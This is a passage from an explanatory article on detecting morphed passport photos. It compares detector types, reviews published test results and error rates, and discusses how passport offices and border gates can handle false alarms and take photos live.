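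The comparison should include a recognition network with a different architecture and a system that crops faces differently. If the grain raised scores only on networks similar to the guide network, it would be a real adversarial signal but of little use against border software the morph's makers had never tested.

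## How can evidence of tampering be brought back into the decision?

Whether or not the grain in an adversarial morph raises its match score, an officer who sees the grain has a reason for suspicion that the score does not contain. A score of 0.54 could come from a morph, or from an honest traveller whose passport photo is nine years old. A stricter threshold rejects both. Telling them apart takes a second measurement with its own threshold:

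$$\text{accept only if}\quad s(I,P) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad t < \kappa$$

Here $s(I,P)$ is the match score between the passport image and the probe, $\tau$ is the match threshold, $t$ is a score for signs of tampering, and $\kappa$ is the highest $t$ the operator will tolerate. A morph detector can compute $t$ from the passport image alone or from both images, and a trained person can make a similar judgement by eye. A passport office can also make the tampering check almost unnecessary by taking the photo itself.

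### Traces in a single photo

A single-image detector needs only the submitted photo, so a passport office can use it before anyone has taken a live photo. It can also work on the original file, at full size and with the hair and shoulders included. This gives it access to ghosting and fine double edges that are missing from a recognition network's smaller, cropped input.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) tested whether larger photos help software detect morphs. Some detectors made fewer errors on larger photos, with little further gain once the eyes were more than 600 pixels apart. At that size, a pixel covers about a tenth of a millimetre of the face, compared with nearly two millimetres in a recognition network's input. But at a fixed threshold, larger photos produced fewer false alarms and more missed morphs, so the threshold has to suit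 the photo's size. An office that set its threshold on small scans and then switched to large digital files could start missing more morphs without noticing.

In that 2020 test, the detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photos. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own software. By August 2025, according to NIST, the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs at the same false alarm rate if they had been trained on morphs from the same program. Their detection rate could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar programs.

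Detectors can miss morphs made by unfamiliar software because they learn whatever differences separate the morphs from the genuine photos in their training set. If one program made all those morphs, a detector can succeed in training by learning only that program's traces. A detector trained to spot doubled edges may not respond to the traces a diffusion model leaves. Greedy-DiM morphs, for example, escaped detectors trained on other kinds of morphs. A criminal can choose software that the detector's developers have never tried.

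Printing and scanning cause a second problem. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tested eight single-image detectors, all trained only on digital images, on 204 genuine photos and 5,483 morphs before and after printing and scanning them. The table shows the detectors' average equal error rate next to the share of morphs that ArcFace matched to both contributors at a false match rate of 0.1%. The results for printed images are from scans at 600 dots per inch.

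| Type of morph | Detectors' error, digital | Detectors' error, printed | ArcFace match rate, digital | ArcFace match rate, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark-based (OpenCV) | 9.3% | 22.5% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Landmark-based (FaceMorpher) | 0.7% | 25.9% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| Landmark-based (Webmorph) | 15.3% | 37.1% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Generated (MIPGAN-I) | 18.1% | 53.3% | 77.0% | 90.2% |
| Generated (MIPGAN-II) | 16.8% | 51.6% | 70.8% | 89.2% |
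| Generated (MorDIFF, a diffusion method) | 5.8% | 60.7% | 92.3% | 96.1% |

After printing, the detectors' average error rate across all morphs rose from 11.0% to 41.9%, not far from guessing, while the morphs matched at least as well as before. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing removes unnatural detail but leaves the coarser shapes that identify a person. They kept the same match thresholds throughout, so a general rise in all similarity scores would produce the same match results in the table.

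Scanning at 600 dots per inch was no better than scanning at 300, so a finer scanner would not solve the problem. The prints measured 70 by 100 millimetres, more than four times the area of the usual passport photo, so a real application would probably preserve even less detail.

Printing and scanning affected the detectors very differently. The error rate of one that analyses fine repeating patterns in the image rose from 5.1% to 77.5%, with most of the errors being missed morphs. The printer's dots had presumably replaced the patterns it relied on. In the 2020 NIST test, by contrast, most detectors wrongly flagged the majority of scanned genuine photos. An office therefore can't assume that a detector that does poorly on scans will flag too many photos rather than miss morphs.

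If a morph has no visible flaws, a single-image detector has to rely on statistical traces. These were enough to detect nearly all of Seibold and colleagues' ghost-free morphs, but two public detectors missed the adjusted StyleGAN portraits.

### When the training morphs are too flawed

A detector trained on morphs with ghosting or seams can learn to recognise those flaws without learning anything about mixed identities. It will then do well in tests on the same kind of morph but miss one that a criminal has retouched.

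Medvedev and colleagues tried to prevent this in MorDeephy with selfmorphs, the one-person blends they labelled as genuine. When half of the images labelled genuine also have ghosting, it is no longer a reliable sign of a morph, and the network has to find some other difference.

The researchers trained the detector with and without selfmorphs and tested both versions on four sets of morphs. The first pair of columns below shows the share of morphs missed when the detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine photos. The second pair shows the share of genuine photos wrongly flagged when the detector misses 10% of morphs.

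| Test morphs | Missed, without selfmorphs | Missed, with selfmorphs | Wrongly flagged, without | Wrongly flagged, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few visible flaws | 48.1% | 40.1% | 41.7% | 49.4% |
| FaceMorpher | 49.8% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 56.2% |
| Webmorph | 98.7% | 77.8% | 71.8% | 71.0% |
| StyleGAN | 91.5% | 79.9% | 60.5% | 69.7% |

Medvedev and colleagues conclude that selfmorphs are important to their method, but the benefit depends on which error rate is held fixed. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the detector missed fewer morphs of every type with selfmorphs than without them. At a fixed rate of missed morphs, adding selfmorphs led to more false alarms on three of the four sets. The first comparison matters more to a passport office, which needs few false alarms. But when the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine photos, it missed 79% to 98% of the morphs.

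Learning to identify people made a larger difference on morphs with few visible flaws. When the researchers dropped that task and trained only on the choice between "morph" and "genuine", the share of these morphs missed rose from 40.1% to 69.7%.

Marija Ivanovska's team at the University of Ljubljana took nearly the opposite approach. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, their SelfMAD method simulates the kinds of flaws found in morphs without making any morphs. The detector learns from a wide range of flaws instead of those typical of one program. Its successor, SelfMAD++, performed best on printed images in the test by Paulo and colleagues, where printing raised its error rate only from 1.1% to 7.3%, though the rate was still 26.5% on printed Webmorph images. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly,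 but flaws are evidently a usable cue if the training set is varied enough.

### Comparing the photo with a live one

A differential detector compares the suspect photo with a trusted photo of the person who presents it. At a border gate, the probe can serve as the trusted photo. The detector can then check for a second person's features, which remain in the morph even after careful retouching.

One method subtracts the embedding of one photo from that of the other and trains a classifier on the differences. Another, called demorphing, tries to undo the blend. If a morph is a weighted average of two aligned photos, and the live photo is a good stand-in for the traveller's share $B$, then rearranging the blending formula gives the other person:

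$$A(p) = \frac{M(p) - \alpha B(p)}{1-\alpha}$$

The subtraction leaves the same person if the passport photo is genuine, but somebody who looks less like the traveller if it is a morph. In practice $\alpha$ is unknown, and the live photo differs from the passport photo in pose and lighting, so newer versions use generative networks for the reconstruction. Other detectors combine identity comparison with a search for artifacts.

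NIST reports that the best differential detectors catch 72% to 90% of morphs across different morphing programs, and that these results vary far less than those of single-image detectors. Its announcement doesn't give a false alarm rate for that range. In May 2026, according to Biometric Update, Ngan said one of the leading detectors caught roughly 72% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate.

Even with a live photo for comparison, a detector can catch some types of morph and miss others. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) tests detectors that work by prompting an AI model. With one prompt, the detector caught all 80 morphs of two types, including MIPGAN-II, but missed 23 of 40 landmark-based ones. Repeating the question three times and flagging a pair of photos if any answer was positive cut the overall miss rate from 23.3% to 19.2%.

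### Morphing the photo a second time

In August 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed using morphing itself as a test. Their method, Face Re-morphing, blends the document photo $D$ evenly with the live photo $L$ to make a new image $R$. It then measures how much closer $R$ is to the live photo than the document photo was:

$$\Delta s = \cos(f(L), f(R)) - \cos(f(D), f(L))$$

Blending two photos of one person gives another picture of that person, so the similarity should barely change. A morph contains only part of the traveller's face, so blending it with the live photo increases the traveller's share of the image.

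| Person in the live photo | Share of the document photo | Share of the new blend | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a genuine passport | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Either contributor to an even morph | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Accomplice in a 70 to 30 morph | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Criminal in a 70 to 30 morph | 30% | 65% | 35 points |

These shares of the blend are not similarity scores, but they explain the pattern in the results. Jin and colleagues tested the method on 400 genuine pairs and 56,000 morph pairs from the FEI collection, using 50/50 and 70/30 blends. The table gives equal error rates averaged over four recognition networks. The first row uses the ordinary match score to detect morphs, with no second blend.

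| Score | Live photo of accomplice | Live photo of criminal | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match score alone | 15% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Re-morphing with a diffusion method | 11% | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| Re-morphing with OpenCV | 12% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Re-morphing with StyleGAN | 24% | 4.5% | 17% |

Most of the separation was already in the match score. Re-morphing with the diffusion method cut the remaining errors by about a third, and it is not obvious why it should help at all. Suppose the new blend landed exactly on the midpoint between the embeddings of $D$ and $L$. If $s$ is the original match score, the formula for the midpoint gives

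$$\Delta s = \sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}} - s$$

This depends only on $s$, and it falls steadily as $s$ rises over any range that matters at a gate. Sorting travellers by $\Delta s$ would then be equivalent to sorting them by match score, so the second blend would add no information.

The improvement must therefore come from differences between real blends and the ideal one. For a genuine pair with a match score of 0.7, the formula predicts an increase of 0.22, but Jin and colleagues measured increases that clustered around zero for genuine pairs. An unusual expression or poor light in the live photo may lower both similarities, and subtracting one from the other would then cancel part of the effect.

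On FRLL, an easier collection, the method could catch 99% of the morphs without flagging any of the 102 genuine pairs when it used OpenCV for the second blend. But the match score alone already had an equal error rate of only 0.43%. The two photos of each person in FRLL differ mainly in expression, so this test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a ten-year-old passport photo.

Face Re-morphing is weakest when the live photo shows the accomplice. The FEI test used OpenCV for the second blend and a setting that missed 1% of the morphs. At that setting, the method wrongly flagged 56% of genuine pairs in the accomplice condition and 3.7% in the criminal condition. A morph weighted towards the accomplice is close to a genuine photo of that person, so adding more of the same face changes little. The method therefore suits a gate, where the criminal has to appear, better than the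 office where the accomplice applies.

The results also depend on the blending program. Using StyleGAN gave worse results than the match score alone, probably because its reconstructions lose some of their likeness to the people in the photos, as they did in the earlier experiments on averaging in W space. Jin and colleagues tested only digital images and left printed and scanned ones for later work.

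Differential detection should still work on a morph without visible flaws, because it doesn't rely on them. It has more trouble with lookalikes. Jin and colleagues expect similarity to change less when the two contributors have similar embeddings, and a careful criminal would choose such an accomplice. Identical twins would be the extreme case. NIST hopes that if developers learn to tell twins apart, the morphing problem "may naturally go away".

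### What false alarms cost a passport office

With so few morphs among the applications, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. If $\pi$ is the share of photos that are morphs, $h$ the share of morphs that the detector catches and $f$ the share of genuine photos it flags, then the chance that a flagged photo is a morph is

$$P(\text{morph} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

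Suppose an office renews a million passports a year and holds an earlier photo of each applicant, so it can use a differential detector. Suppose also that the detector performs as Ngan described in 2026, with $h = 0.72$ and $f = 0.01$. Nobody knows $\pi$. *State of the Art in Biometrics* (Grother, Ngan and Watson, 2024) cited a 2020 talk that put the number of reported cases across the European Union at more than 1,000, but that count leaves out morphs that went unnoticed. The table therefore uses three values of $\pi$.

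| Morphs among applications | Morphs submitted | Morphs caught | False alarms | Flagged photos that are morphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 720 | 9,990 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 72 | 9,999 | 1 in 140 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 7 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,390 |

In the case shown in the middle row, examiners who spent 15 minutes on each flagged photo would need about 2,500 hours a year, or 35 hours for each morph found. An office that handles a million renewals could probably supply those hours. Keeping examiners alert may be harder, because 139 of every 140 flags would be false. About 10,000 honest applicants would also have to wait, and some would have to travel to have a new photo taken.

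*FATE MORPH*, NIST's public results page, compares detectors at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the detector would raise about 3,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, but it would also catch fewer morphs.

A second check on the flagged photos helps much more, if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an independent detector with the same error rates examined all 10,071 flagged photos in the middle row, it would flag 52 of the morphs and about 100 of the genuine photos, so roughly one in three photos flagged twice would be a morph. However, the office would then catch only half of all the morphs. Two real detectors would also not be fully independent, because ten years of ageing could mislead both.

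In their 2025 guidance, Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency with little morph fraud set a high detection threshold and limit flags to the number its staff can investigate in a day. Where fraud is more likely, they suggest a lower threshold, provided the agency has a sensible way to handle the extra flags. For example, it could ask flagged applicants who enrol remotely to come to an office instead.

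At a gate, the detector's false alarms stop genuine travellers in addition to those the recognition system already rejects. Ngan and Grother mention making the recognition system slightly less strict to compensate. They acknowledge that this might let more impostors through. It would also let more morphs match, so the detector would have to catch more morphs than the change lets in. Their other suggestion is to skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photo themselves. This seems safer, as long as the gate also checks when the country issued the passport.

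### What an investigator can add

A flag is only a reason to look more closely. Ngan and Grother recommend starting with a visual inspection, which brings the flaws that people notice into the decision. The examiner should have the submitted file at its original size, since a 15-kilobyte copy may have lost the fine doubling around the iris. A digital submission may also contain metadata about the camera, the date or the editing software. This might even include the name of a morphing program, though a careful attacker would remove it.

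Inspecting a photo by itself is a weak safeguard, since professionals in the Godage study averaged 59% on single photos. Comparison works better, and Ngan and Grother advise examiners to check whether scars, moles and ear shape match an earlier photo or the person at the desk. Averaging two faces can make a mole disappear, which someone who sees only the morph would not notice. A missing mole can therefore expose a morph with no visible artifacts, although make-up can also hide a mole and surgery can remove one.

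At the border, the officer can take a better live photo than the gate did, then compare the two live photos and the passport photo with one another. The two live photos should match each other best, and the passport photo should match the better live photo more closely than the gate's. If the passport photo still scores far below the usual range for one person, and the passport is only a year or two old, ageing is an unlikely explanation and a morph becomes more plausible. This check relies on a morph's reduced score, which can still be high enough to pass the gate, so it doesn't depend on visible flaws.

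A passport office with a photo database can search it for faces that match the new picture. A genuine renewal should return the applicant's earlier photos with very high similarity scores. A morph may return photos of two different people, or of one person with scores that are high but lower than expected. The search misses the morph if the database has no photo of the other person whose face was blended in and the lower score looks like the effect of ordinary ageing.

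Some passports also store fingerprints or iris images, which officials often collect in person. A criminal travelling on an accomplice's passport would normally fail a fingerprint check, however good the morph is. Ngan cited Singapore's Changi Airport, which uses more than one biometric, as an example.

The Norwegian ID Centre offers government staff a course in detecting morphs. Such training helps people spot visible flaws, but it has helped much less with carefully retouched morphs. At the 2026 workshop, the psychologist David Robertson recommended choosing border staff who are naturally good at matching unfamiliar faces. They may cope better with retouched morphs than people who have only learned to look for ghost edges.

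### Taking the photo at the office

The most reliable defence is to have an official photograph the applicant and put the image directly into the application, so that nobody has an opportunity to blend in a second face. This doesn't help a recognition network detect flaws, but it works equally well against crude and perfect morphs.

In 2024, Grother and colleagues listed Norway and Sweden as countries that already took passport photos live, with Germany due to follow in 2025. They gave Finland and France as examples of countries that used certified photographers. The United States still accepted printed photos by post.

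Using certified photographers saves applicants a long journey, but the agency has to trust the photographer and the connection that carries the photo. Ngan and Grother advise vetting the staff and sending photos straight to the agency. Unattended photo booths and phone apps need more protection, because someone could hold up a tablet showing a morph or feed a file directly into the software. Without a reliable test for a live face, a booth would make a morph seem more trustworthy because of where it came from.

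Live capture also protects only passports issued under the new rules. A border gate has to accept documents from countries that still take photos by post, and passports already issued with morphs stay valid until they expire.
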